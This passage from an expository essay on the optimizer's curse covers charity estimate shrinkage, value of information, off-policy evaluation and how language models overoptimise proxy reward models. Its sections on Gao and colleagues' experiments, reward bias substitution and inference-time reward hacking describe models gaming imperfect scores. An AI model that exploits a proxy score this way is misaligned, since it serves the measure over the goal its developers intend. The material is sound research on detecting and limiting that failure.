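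The result depends on the error growing in proportion to the claim. If the error's SD stayed at 10, a claim of 100 would have a posterior mean of 0.99, ten times that of a claim of 10. The shape of the prior also matters. In the comments on GiveWell's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agrees that estimates need adjusting but argues that a normal or lognormal prior is wrong for such extreme cases. He adds that even ordinary health programmes do not fit a lognormal distribution exactly, since some do harm and others save more money than they cost.

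Another commenter, David Barry, shows how much the width of the prior matters. He takes an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumes it is at the edge of the best 5 percent of charities. If the middle 95 percent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical cost per life is about $4,500. If they differ only by a factor of 10, the typical cost is about $260.

The effect on the corrected estimate can be much smaller. Suppose the noise in the $100 figure has an SD of half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3. The corrected cost is then about $214 under either prior, because the wider prior has a higher typical cost but also shrinks the estimate less. If the noise SD is a full order of magnitude, the corrected costs are about $670 and $240, so the choice of prior matters more for rougher estimates.

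The funder often does not know how noisy an estimate is. Suppose, as before, that the programmes' true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25. Half the scores have a noise variance of 0.05 and the other half 2, but the funder cannot tell which are which. The expected true value is then 0.40 for a score of 0.9, but only 0.23 for a score of 2.0. The higher score almost certainly comes from one of the noisier estimates, so it is reasonable to distrust a result that looks too good.

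Karnofsky also opposes arbitrary discounts, such as cutting every estimate by 90 percent, because the right discount depends on the estimate's noise. In titotal's simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you*, the chosen charity's estimate was typically about 25 percent too high. The funder's winning score, by contrast, is 0.96 too high in logarithms, so it overstates the benefit per pound by a factor of about 2.6. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid, which supports a large discount for that source's figures.

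Karnofsky doubts that people can usually state the prior formally. The prior for a deworming charity might describe other deworming charities, all health charities or all charitable spending, and data on their average value are lacking. He prefers to rely on intuition and to give more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of evidence support.

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, accepts the Bayesian correction for organisations with plenty of data on past estimates and measured results, but argues that most charitable decisions lack such data. An invented prior then makes a guess look like a sound calculation. As an example, the author estimates the chance that he will live to see a working computer emulation of a human brain. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.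 He suggests comparing several models and funding work whose results people can observe.

These are good reasons not to trust a single invented prior, but ranking by raw scores doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives the same order as an extremely wide prior. The chooser can instead try a range of priors and see whether the choice changes. With a prior mean of 0, the vaccination programme beats the tutoring programme for any prior SD below 0.67. The funder therefore only needs to judge whether programmes typically differ from the average by less than a factor of about 2. If the choice changes within the plausible range, as it easily could for the brain-emulation example, the formula can't determine which option to choose.

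### Whether an ideal Bayesian suffers the curse

Some commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* object that the curse only affects people who treat unbiased estimates as posterior means, since a proper Bayesian would already have included the prior. The proof above supports this objection. A reader of Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* wondered how the curse could exist, since correct conditional expectations average out to the right overall value. The reader's own explanation was that the chooser has only estimates of those expectations.

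Another commenter replies that the world is always more complex than any model of it, so even a superintelligence would have the problem. The proof assumes that the prior and the noise model are correct. A Bayesian with the wrong model expects no disappointment but can still be disappointed on average. Recalculating the posterior means with the same wrong model would not help.

The data may also have been selected in a way that the model ignores. The statistician Philip Dawid argued that a Bayesian need not adjust for having picked the winner. He reasoned that the scores already determine which option won, so learning its identity adds no information. Mudd and colleagues explain that this holds when each experiment tests a different change and the prior describes the whole collection. It fails if a company tests the same change repeatedly and uses only the successful results.

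A funder has the same problem if a charity runs five equally noisy trials of one programme and reports only the best. That result is on average 1.16 noise SDs too high. To correct it, the funder has to know about the other four trials and include them in the model.

So an ideal Bayesian with a correct model does not suffer the curse, but real choosers can't assume that their own models are correct.

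### What shrinkage cannot repair

A correction based on repeated measurements does not account for specification error, so it removes only part of the overstatement. In the empirical Bayes example, the factor of 0.51 reduces the winning score from 1.53 to 0.78. That is the correct expected value of F, but the expected value of the goal is only 0.57. If the funder eliminated the noise, the factor would rise to 1 and the correction would disappear, but the winner's score would still overstate the goal by 0.29 on average.

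A funder who has some evidence about the specification error can add its variance to the noise variance. Adding the running example's 0.09 lowers the tutoring programme's corrected score to 0.52 and the vaccination programme's to 0.58. The vaccination programme still comes first, but its lead shrinks from 0.15 to 0.06.

This does not help when the formula fails at the extremes. For example, multiplying all the coach's straight-line predictions by the same positive factor would still leave 30 hours of training a week ranked first, although the true result there was −15.

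A normal model also handles rare gross errors badly. In the earlier example, true values have an SD of 1, ordinary noise has an SD of 0.5, and one score in a hundred is also 5 too high. The table compares a normal model that has the correct total error variance with a model that includes the gross errors.

| Score | Normal model | Model with gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
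| 5.5 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Under the normal model, the best choice is always the option with the highest score. Under the model with gross errors, a score of 5.5 is almost certainly an error, and the best choice is the option that scored 3. Mudd and colleagues' method shrinks the highest scores least, so it would make the normal model's mistake worse here. Their tests with heavy tails changed the distribution of the true effects and kept the noise normal.

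They recommend simulating many sets of scores from the assumed model and comparing them with the real set, which can reveal some of these failures. In the funder's normal model, the highest of 20 scores exceeds 2.9 in only about 1 in 250 simulated sets. A real score that high would suggest that the model is missing either a few outstanding programmes or a few very large errors. The funder cannot tell which from the simulation, so the next step is to check that programme's data.

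## Choosing between more selection and better measurement

When all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage makes the winner's score more realistic without changing which programme wins. To choose a better programme, the funder must consider more candidates or measure them more accurately, both of which help in the normal model.

| Change | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.96 |
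| No errors in reach or cost | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Error in effect halved | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 100 candidates instead of 20 | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Error in effect halved and 100 candidates | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Halving the largest error is better than removing both of the smaller ones. Looking at 100 candidates improves the choice even more, but it also makes the winner's score more misleading when the winner is compared with a programme outside the list.

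The funder also has to consider cost. Suppose the error in each effect estimate comes only from the trial's small size, so halving the error takes four times as many participants. The funder can afford four times its current total number of participants and can divide them among any number of programmes.

| Programmes | Participants in each trial, compared with now | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
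| 20 | 4 times | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 2 times | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 1.33 times | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| 80 | The same | 0.74 | 1.25 |

Forty programmes give nearly the best true lead, with a much smaller overstatement than 80 do. With 160 programmes and half as many participants in each trial, the lead falls to about 0.70. These figures assume that the added programmes are as good on average as the first 20. A funder that began with the most promising programmes would gain less from a wider search.

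### Why a wider search needs light tails

The advantage of a wider search can disappear if a few scores are badly wrong, for example if one score in a hundred is 100 times too high because someone left two zeros off the cost.

| Rule | True lead with normal errors only | True lead with the missing zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Best of 20, error in effect halved | 0.67 | 0.55 |
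| Best of 100 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Random choice among the top 5 of 100 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The chance that at least one score contains this mistake is 18 percent among 20 programmes and 63 percent among 100. A score with the mistake nearly always ranks first. If the errors were light-tailed, a very high score would still be evidence of real merit. The funder should therefore look for gross errors before widening the search. With 100 candidates, finding and correcting them would more than double the true lead, from 0.33 to 0.77.

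### When a measurement is worth buying

A measurement can improve a decision only if at least one possible result would change the choice. Its value is the expected true value of the option chosen after seeing the result, minus the expected true value of the option chosen without it.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* proves that this value cannot be negative for someone who then chooses optimally. The proof considers a fact that is either true or false. For any single action, the expected payoff is a straight-line function of the probability that the fact is true. Someone who picks the best action at each probability gets the highest of these lines, which is a curve that bends upwards wherever the best action changes. New information moves the probability up or down but leaves its average unchanged, so by Jensen's inequality the average payoff rises or stays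 the same. If one action is best whatever the result, the payoff stays on a single straight line and the information has no value.

The tutoring and vaccination programmes from the discussion of shrinkage illustrate this. Tutoring has a corrected score of 0.60, with remaining uncertainty of 0.38 (SD), and vaccination has a corrected score of 0.75, with remaining uncertainty of 0.20. Learning the true value of tutoring would be worth 0.09 on average, compared with 0.03 for vaccination. The funder should therefore study tutoring first, even though vaccination is more likely to be the better programme.

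A second tutoring trial as noisy as the first would change the choice only if it gave a score above 1.09, and the chance of that is about 24 percent. The trial is worth about 0.03, or 3 percent more good per pound, so a funder with £1 million to spend should pay no more than about £30,000 for it. Studying a third programme with a corrected score of 0.1 and an SD of 0.2 would be worth almost nothing, because no plausible result would lead the funder to choose it.

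For the same reason, the funder does not need to measure all 20 programmes again. Repeating the effect trial for every programme and averaging each programme's two estimates would raise the true lead from 0.57 to 0.63. Doing this for only the two highest-scoring programmes would raise it to about 0.61, so two new trials would give about two-thirds of the gain from twenty. If the funder could measure the goal itself exactly for those two programmes, the lead would be about 0.74.

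The proof assumes that the chooser interprets the information correctly. The coach who followed a straight line made worse choices with more accurate hours, because the line gave the wrong advice about extreme training plans. Information also takes effort to use. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* compares a detailed forecast with a simpler one and finds that the simpler one is better if the cost of attention per unit of information exceeds

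(value lost by simplifying)/(information saved).

This applies only when the user cannot easily get a summary of the detailed forecast. A funder whose staff can turn a long report into a clear recommendation gets most of the benefit of both the detail and the summary.

### Ways to limit selection

A chooser who cannot get better measurements, and suspects that the score is unreliable among the top scorers, can select less strongly. The simplest way is to consider fewer candidates. Another is to choose at random among the top-scoring fraction, a method the AI researcher Jessica Taylor called quantilization. In the example with the missing zeros, choosing at random among the top 5 of 100 programmes does better than picking the highest scorer of 20, both with and without the gross errors.

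Choosing at random from the top fraction q of options also limits the harm from rare disasters. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before selection, so the expected harm can rise by a factor of at most 1/q. This limit is 20 for the top 5 percent, whereas choosing the best of 100 can make an option up to 100 times as likely.

When a process improves options step by step, as in training a language model, the developer can stop early or use the KL penalty described earlier. If P is the new distribution of outputs and Q the original one, the KL divergence is

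KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum covers every possible output y. This is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become.

For best-of-n selection, suppose no two outputs have the same score, and let u be the fraction of ordinary outputs that score below the selected one. Before selection, u is evenly distributed between 0 and 1. After selection its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average of ln u is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

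ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Many papers treated this formula as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it gives only an upper limit when the number of possible outputs is finite. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), but the formula keeps growing without bound as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n candidates are unlikely to include the same output twice, as is usual with long answers.

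A small divergence limits how much selection can add to the overstatement if the errors themselves have a limited range. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the inequality

change in average error ≤ M√(KL/2),

where M is the distance between the lowest and highest possible error. Suppose a score is never more than 10 points too high or too low, so that M is 20. Choosing the best of four then raises the average error by at most about 11 points. At 19 candidates the limit reaches 20 points, which is no longer informative because the average error could never change by more than that. If the errors have no maximum and a heavy tail, a KL penalty may give no protection at all.

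### How true reward rises and falls

Much later research on overoptimisation builds on the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by which one the gold model scored higher, then trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels.

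They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

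The peak's location depends strongly on β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n selection peaks at a divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates, with a gain of 1. Halving β doubles the gain and moves the peak to a divergence of 16, or about 24 million candidates. A moderate improvement in the proxy can therefore move the peak beyond any number of candidates a developer would try.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it still fitted well when they tested it on up to 60,000. As the proxy grew, α and β both changed smoothly in best-of-n selection, while in reinforcement learning α stayed nearly constant and β fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. A larger language model gained less from optimisation against the same proxy, but its gold reward peaked at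 almost the same divergence.

The curves show averages over many questions, and a few individual cases give little information about where the average peaks. For example, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one proxy chose "A sponge" from 10 answers (gold score 0.48), an answer about a tornado from 100 (−0.34) and one about a pothole from 30,000 (0.55).

Gao and colleagues linked the constants α and β to different Goodhart effects. The highest of n normal scores grows roughly in proportion to d, and in the normal model the true reward is a fixed share of that score, so it would also rise almost linearly. They therefore attributed the gap between the proxy score's slope and α to the regressional effect. They attributed the downward bend, measured by β, mostly to the extremal effect, because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.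 This interpretation is plausible, but they did not vary the two causes separately.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not measurably increase the gold reward at any given divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also estimated the benefit of collecting new judgements and retraining the proxy k times during optimisation. If α and β stay the same and each round covers an equal share of d, the gold reward rises by βd ln k. They interpreted retraining as reducing the extremal effect but not the regressional one.

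The gold model is an imperfect substitute for human intentions, so the experiment leaves out part of the specification error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted their results, with GPT-4 as the judge. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall more clearly than any particular formula.

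### A geometric reason to stop

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explained in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* how a process that follows a good proxy can begin to do harm. They represented behaviour as a list of how often an agent takes each action in each situation. The possible lists form a shape with flat sides, and the true reward and the proxy each rise fastest in a fixed direction. If the angle between those directions is less than 90 degrees, following the proxy through the interior of the shape also raises the true reward. When the process reaches a side, it has to turn and move along it, which may lower the true reward.

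A simpler example has the same geometry. A helpline has up to 10 staff, with x on long calls and y on short ones. The proxy is the number of calls answered, x + 3y, while the goal is 3x + y. If the manager starts with no staff, the proxy rises fastest when they add three people to short calls for every one added to long calls. Both proxy and goal rise until the helpline has 2.5 staff on long calls and 7.5 on short ones. After that, the manager can raise the proxy only by moving staff from long calls to short ones. Moving all of them raises the proxy from 25 to 30 and lowers the goal from 15 to 10.

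Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It stops the process when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest rate. Below that threshold, at least one goal within θ of the proxy would begin to fall. In the helpline example, the angle is 53 degrees and its sine is 0.8. Moving staff from long calls to short ones raises the proxy at only 0.45 of the steepest rate, so the rule stops at the staff limit. A manager who was sure the angle was less than 26 degrees could safely continue.

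Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. With the correct θ, the rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3 percent depends on the environments and proxies they chose, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

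The rule suits choices where a decline would be much worse than a missed gain. If θ is too small, the protection can fail completely, and if it is too large, the process stops sooner than necessary. Estimating θ usually requires some measurements of the goal.

### Where the score's errors lie

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares ways of optimising a score in a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model has five possible outputs and two alternative scores.

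| Output | Original probability | True value | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without selection, the average true value of an output is 0.31. Best-of-n selection with score A raises this average to a peak of 0.68 at eight candidates. With more candidates, the average falls towards 0.10 as output e becomes almost certain to be selected, and from 87 candidates onwards it is lower than it would be without selection. A method that can shift probability freely among the outputs peaks at 0.67 and drops to 0.40 at the strongest setting tried. A method that can only shift probability along one fixed pattern ends at 0.60 because it cannot concentrate on e.

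The restriction gives no such protection with score B, which greatly overrates the most common output. The restricted method ends at a true value of 0.04, and best-of-n selection lowers the average to 0.18 with just two candidates. A method that stays close to ordinary behaviour is therefore safe only if the score has no large errors on ordinary outputs.

Ordinary testing would reveal the fault in score B much more easily than the fault in score A. Across the original outputs, score B's correlation with the true value is −0.43, while score A's is 0.93. A check of 20 random outputs has a 44 percent chance of missing both d and e, the two that score A greatly overrates. The example is artificial and includes no language model, but it shows that selecting from fewer than 100 candidates can do harm even when the score correlates highly with the true value.

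### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A natural response to a known fault in a score is to correct it and continue optimising. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that this can shift the optimisation pressure to a different fault. Because reward models often favour long answers, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a reward that subtracted a penalty for length. They compared two penalty strengths with no penalty and ran each version four times.

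| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate, although its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. The shorter format may also have reduced accuracy directly. The experiment used one language model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The 2024 study of direct alignment methods also found that correcting for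 length did not reduce overoptimisation and might have worsened it.

In the funder's normal model, removing one error improves the choice, even though the remaining errors then have more influence. Lamparth and colleagues got a worse result after correcting their score because the correction led their model to produce different answers, on which the score's other faults had more effect.

They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot rule this out. A score can look the same on that set in four cases that differ only in the language model the developer starts from, yet optimising it raises the true reward in two cases and lowers it in the other two. Knowing the true reward of every answer in the set does not help, because the trained model may write answers unlike those in the set.

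None of the 30 published correction methods in the survey came with enough evidence to confirm that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. The survey recommends optimising the corrected score with at least two different starting models, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the resulting answers. These tests can only detect a shift towards a fault that someone has chosen to measure.

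### Choosing a stopping point without seeing the goal

The score alone cannot show when to stop, because it usually keeps rising after performance on the goal has begun to fall. Waiting for the score to level off is no more reliable. *EvalStop* (2026) compares stopping rules for language-model training. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss (the quantity that training minimises) levelled off caught only 38 percent of the overoptimised runs and wrongly stopped 25 percent of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point cut short about 65 percent of the healthy runs. A rule based on outside evaluations wrongly stopped only 1.5 percent of the healthy runs, and 98 percent of the runs it stopped were overoptimised.

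*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect score must eventually lower the true reward. It also offers HedgeTune, a method for finding the best strength of selection. HedgeTune needs a separate source of information about the true reward, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out.

A little of this information can be enough. Suppose a developer measures the goal at two moderate levels of best-of-n selection and finds an average gain of 0.75 at d = 1 and 1.0 at d = 2. If the formula from Gao and colleagues applies, then α = 1 and β = 0.25, and the peak is at about 150 candidates. If the first gain could be wrong by 0.05 either way, the estimated peak ranges from about 80 to 430 candidates. But the curve is so flat near its peak that stopping anywhere in this range loses less than 2 percent of the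 possible gain. The larger risk is that the formula does not apply, as with rare gross errors of a fixed size, where the true value falls and later recovers.

When nobody can measure the goal, the stopping point must depend on what the funder believes about the errors. In the example with the missing zeros, moving from 20 to 100 programmes adds 0.20 to the true lead if the errors are normal and subtracts 0.14 if the gross errors are present. The wider search therefore has the better expected result unless the funder thinks the probability of gross errors is more than about 60 percent. A funder who cares more about avoiding a bad result than about achieving the best average would stop at 20 programmes even if that probability were somewhat lower.

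The funder can avoid that bet by checking the cost figures of the leading programmes, which would reveal most missing zeros. When a score has never been tested at the level of selection the chooser plans to use, measuring the goal itself for a few of the highest-ranked options usually helps more than adding candidates. The chooser should plan how often to use those measurements, because repeatedly selecting on them makes them part of the score.

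## Testing the choice with measurements that did not make it

A measurement that helped to choose an option is a biased check on it. The funder's winning programme scores 1.53 on average because the funder picked the highest of 20 scores. If the funder measures that programme's reach, effect and cost again, with errors independent of the first ones, the new score averages 0.78.

### Why a second measurement is unbiased

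Let c be the option with the highest first score. Its second score is F_c + e, where e is the new error. The first scores alone determine c, and they contain no information about e. So if the new error averages zero for every option, it also averages zero for c, however many options there are.

Like shrinkage based on repeated measurements, testing the choice with new measurements removes only the overstatement due to noise, so 0.78 is still above the winner's expected true lead of 0.57. The errors in the new measurements must also be independent of those in the first. If the same enthusiastic manager supplies the figures both times, the second score will repeat part of the first overstatement.

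A single new score is also imprecise, and in about one case in seven it would put the winner below the average programme. A plain average of the two scores would reduce the noise but keep half the bias that the second score was meant to remove.

### What splitting the data costs

A funder who cannot collect new data can hold back part of the existing data. Suppose the error in each effect estimate comes only from the trial's size, and the funder uses half the participants to choose and the other half to check. Halving the sample doubles the variance of that error to 0.5 in the scores used for choosing, which lowers the winner's true lead from 0.57 to 0.49. Running one new trial of the winner instead would leave the lead at 0.57.

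The funder could also choose using each half of the data in turn, check each choice against the other half, and average the two results. But the two choices may be different programmes. The average then describes how well the funder does when choosing from half the data, not how good any one programme is.

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, measured this trade-off for rules that decide which people to treat. Fitting and judging the rules on separate parts of the data reduced the bias by 58 to 92 percent in eight artificial settings with known effects. A common shortcut splits the data only for the model that predicts outcomes and still fits the rule on all the data. This gave more optimistic estimates than not splitting at all.

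### When the check is another prediction

A rule that assigns different people to different treatments is harder to check, because nobody knows how a person would have fared under a treatment they did not receive. Many researchers fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. For *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined how common this is by searching the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 for papers that fitted a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement.

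Of the 55 papers in the survey, 53 judged the decision by a model's predictions, and 35 of those used the same fitted model to choose and to judge. Twenty-five papers defended the result by citing the model's accuracy, and 19 by citing its stability across samples. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement. The survey covers one journal and does not show that any particular gain was false.

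Bastani and colleagues identify four defences of this practice: the model is accurate and stable, past treatments were assigned at random, the model is rich enough to include the truth, and the models for choosing and judging were trained on separate samples. Two constructions show that these defences can fail.

Suppose a treatment has a dose between 0 and 1, and its benefit rises in proportion to the dose, reaches 10 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data on random doses fits a straight line through zero. The line explains 96 percent of the variance in benefit and predicts a benefit of 9.95 at a dose of 1, so the analyst chooses that dose. Because random doses gave an average benefit of 5, the analyst reports a gain of about 5, but the actual result is a loss of 5.

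A second sample would produce the same line, so splitting the data does not help. This is an extremal effect like the one in the coach's example, and the model is too simple to represent the true relationship. Bastani and colleagues accept that such a sudden drop is unlikely for a single dose. They expect similar errors to be easier to find when a model has many inputs, because it can then be wrong on many rare combinations of them.

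The second construction uses a model that does include the truth. Past refugees went at random to town A or town B, but nearly all went to B. A person's outcome in either town is bx plus noise, where x is a personal characteristic with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, so moving people achieves nothing. The model has one coefficient for x and another for x in town B only. Since almost everyone went to B, the data determine the sum of the two coefficients but give little information about each one separately.

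The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so divides b equally between the two. The fitted model correctly predicts bx in town B but predicts bx/2 in town A. People with a negative x therefore seem better off in A. The predicted average gain from sending them there is b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2b, but the true gain is zero. A model fitted to a second sample has the same error.

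If the share of refugees in town A stayed fixed, enough data would correct this error, so the proof lets the share shrink as the sample grows. Real datasets often have a similar problem, because a larger sample usually covers more kinds of people and places, some of them rare.

### A simulation where no assignment could help

Bastani and colleagues then tested a real application. In 2018, Bansak and other researchers proposed assigning refugees to American locations by predicted employment. That study and a later one by another group estimated that such methods would raise employment by 22 to 75 percent.

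The simulation imitated the 2018 setting, with 43 locations of limited capacity, 33,000 past refugees for training the model and 1,000 new ones to assign. Each person's chance of finding work was the average of a personal factor and a location factor. Swapping two refugees between locations changes their individual chances but not the total, so every assignment that fills the same places gives the same expected employment.

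The 2018 method, which predicts employment with many small decision trees, still showed estimated gains of around 60 percent. Two other kinds of model gave smaller false gains, although their order changed in other versions of the simulation. Judging the assignment with models trained on resampled data reduced the false gain for some kinds of model but not others.

The simulation shows that this way of judging can make a large gain appear where none exists. As Bastani and colleagues say, the simulation does not show that the real assignments were ineffective.

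### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) uses only outcomes that people really had. It considers the people whose past treatment happens to match the new rule, and gives more weight to those whose treatment was unlikely. If person i had a probability πᵢ of receiving the treatment that the new rule recommends, the estimated average outcome is

(1/N) Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ,

where N is the number of people in the test data, Yᵢ is the outcome, and the sum covers only the matches. Each person enters the sum with probability πᵢ and weight 1/πᵢ. Their average contribution is therefore exactly their outcome under the new rule.

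The estimate is valid under four conditions:

- Past treatment was random, or depended only on recorded characteristics that the probabilities take into account.
- Every treatment that the new rule recommends had some chance of occurring.
- One person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Sending many refugees with the same skills to one town could break this condition.
- Nobody used the test outcomes to choose the rule.

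The main drawback is variance. If analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of N, as they often do, and the new rule fills each of K locations in the same proportions as before, the variance of the estimate is about (K − 1)v/N, where v is the variance of individual outcomes. With 43 locations, 1,000 refugees and an employment rate of 34 percent, the standard error is 9.7 percentage points. A true gain of 60 percent, or about 20 points, would be only just large enough to detect. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would require about 24,000 refugees.

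Bastani and colleagues call this situation "medium data". There are enough records to train a model that looks accurate but too few to check it precisely, so the biased estimate looks more convincing than the unbiased one.

Augmented IPW combines the two approaches by starting with the model's predictions for everyone and correcting them with the weighted prediction errors of the people who match. If the probabilities are known, the result is unbiased however poor the model is, and a good model reduces the variance. Ordinary IPW can become much worse when analysts estimate the probabilities. In Li's benchmark, the failure rate of ordinary IPW rose from 6 percent of test cases to between 37 and 63 percent, while the augmented version hardly changed.

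After Bastani and colleagues privately shared their criticism, the refugee researchers applied both methods to real records. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, report these gains in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Data | Model's own estimate | IPW | Augmented IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
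| Original data, small locations combined | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Updated data and models | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

A further variant gave similar gains with narrower intervals that excluded zero. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse, their name for the optimizer's curse, did not drive the original results. They suggest that their models had shrunk the differences between locations enough to offset it.

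The new estimates make it less likely that the gain is entirely imaginary, but most of the intervals are also consistent with a gain half as large as the model's estimate. The rows include many of the same refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies would be.

### Choosing a rule that the data can verify

The variance of IPW depends on the rule as well as the data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, therefore propose choosing a rule partly by how well its benefit can be confirmed on the test data. Their method uses two quantities, the expected improvement and that improvement divided by its standard error (the z-score). It calculates the best available combinations of the two, and the user chooses among them.

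Suppose 200 people each had an even chance of getting a treatment that raises everyone's outcome by 1, from an average of −0.5 to 0.5. Outcomes have an SD of 3 in one half of the group and 12 in the other. Treating everyone has an expected improvement of 0.5 over the old policy and a z-score of 0.8. Treating everyone in the half with an SD of 3 and leaving the other half at even odds has an expected improvement of 0.25, but a z-score of 1.7.

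The highest z-score comes from treating everyone in the first half and raising the chance of treatment in the second from 50 to about 53 percent. Rules chosen this way stay close to past practice where outcomes are noisy, because large changes there add more uncertainty than evidence. In this example, the rule gives up about half of the expected improvement. That may be worthwhile if an organisation will adopt only a proven change, but otherwise treating everyone is the better choice.

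### Using the same test set in every round

People who improve something step by step often test every version on the same data. Hu and Tang (2026) studied this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, a model proposed four new versions of its instructions. The program kept the best version if it scored higher than the current one on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 questions. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that were not used for selection.

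They wrote down their main hypotheses before the first run and ran each condition eight times. The table gives average results in percentage points for models with 1.5 billion (1.5B) or 7 billion (7B) parameters.

| Model and task | Excess of final score over held-out accuracy, 16 questions | Excess, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
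| 1.5B, classifying questions | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, classifying questions | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, classifying bank messages | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, school mathematics | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256. The larger set also led to better instructions for classifying questions, but made no clear difference on the other two tasks.

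The error grew over the rounds. After allowing for the starting instruction's own error, Hu and Tang found that with 16 questions the current instruction's score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the last ten.

### How every accepted change can look like a gain

Hu and Tang model a proposal's measured gain as its true gain plus two errors, one from scoring the proposal and one from scoring the current instruction. All four proposals share the second error. Accepting only positive measured gains selects for favourable errors. This has a large effect when most proposals are harmful, as they were here. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of proposals improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

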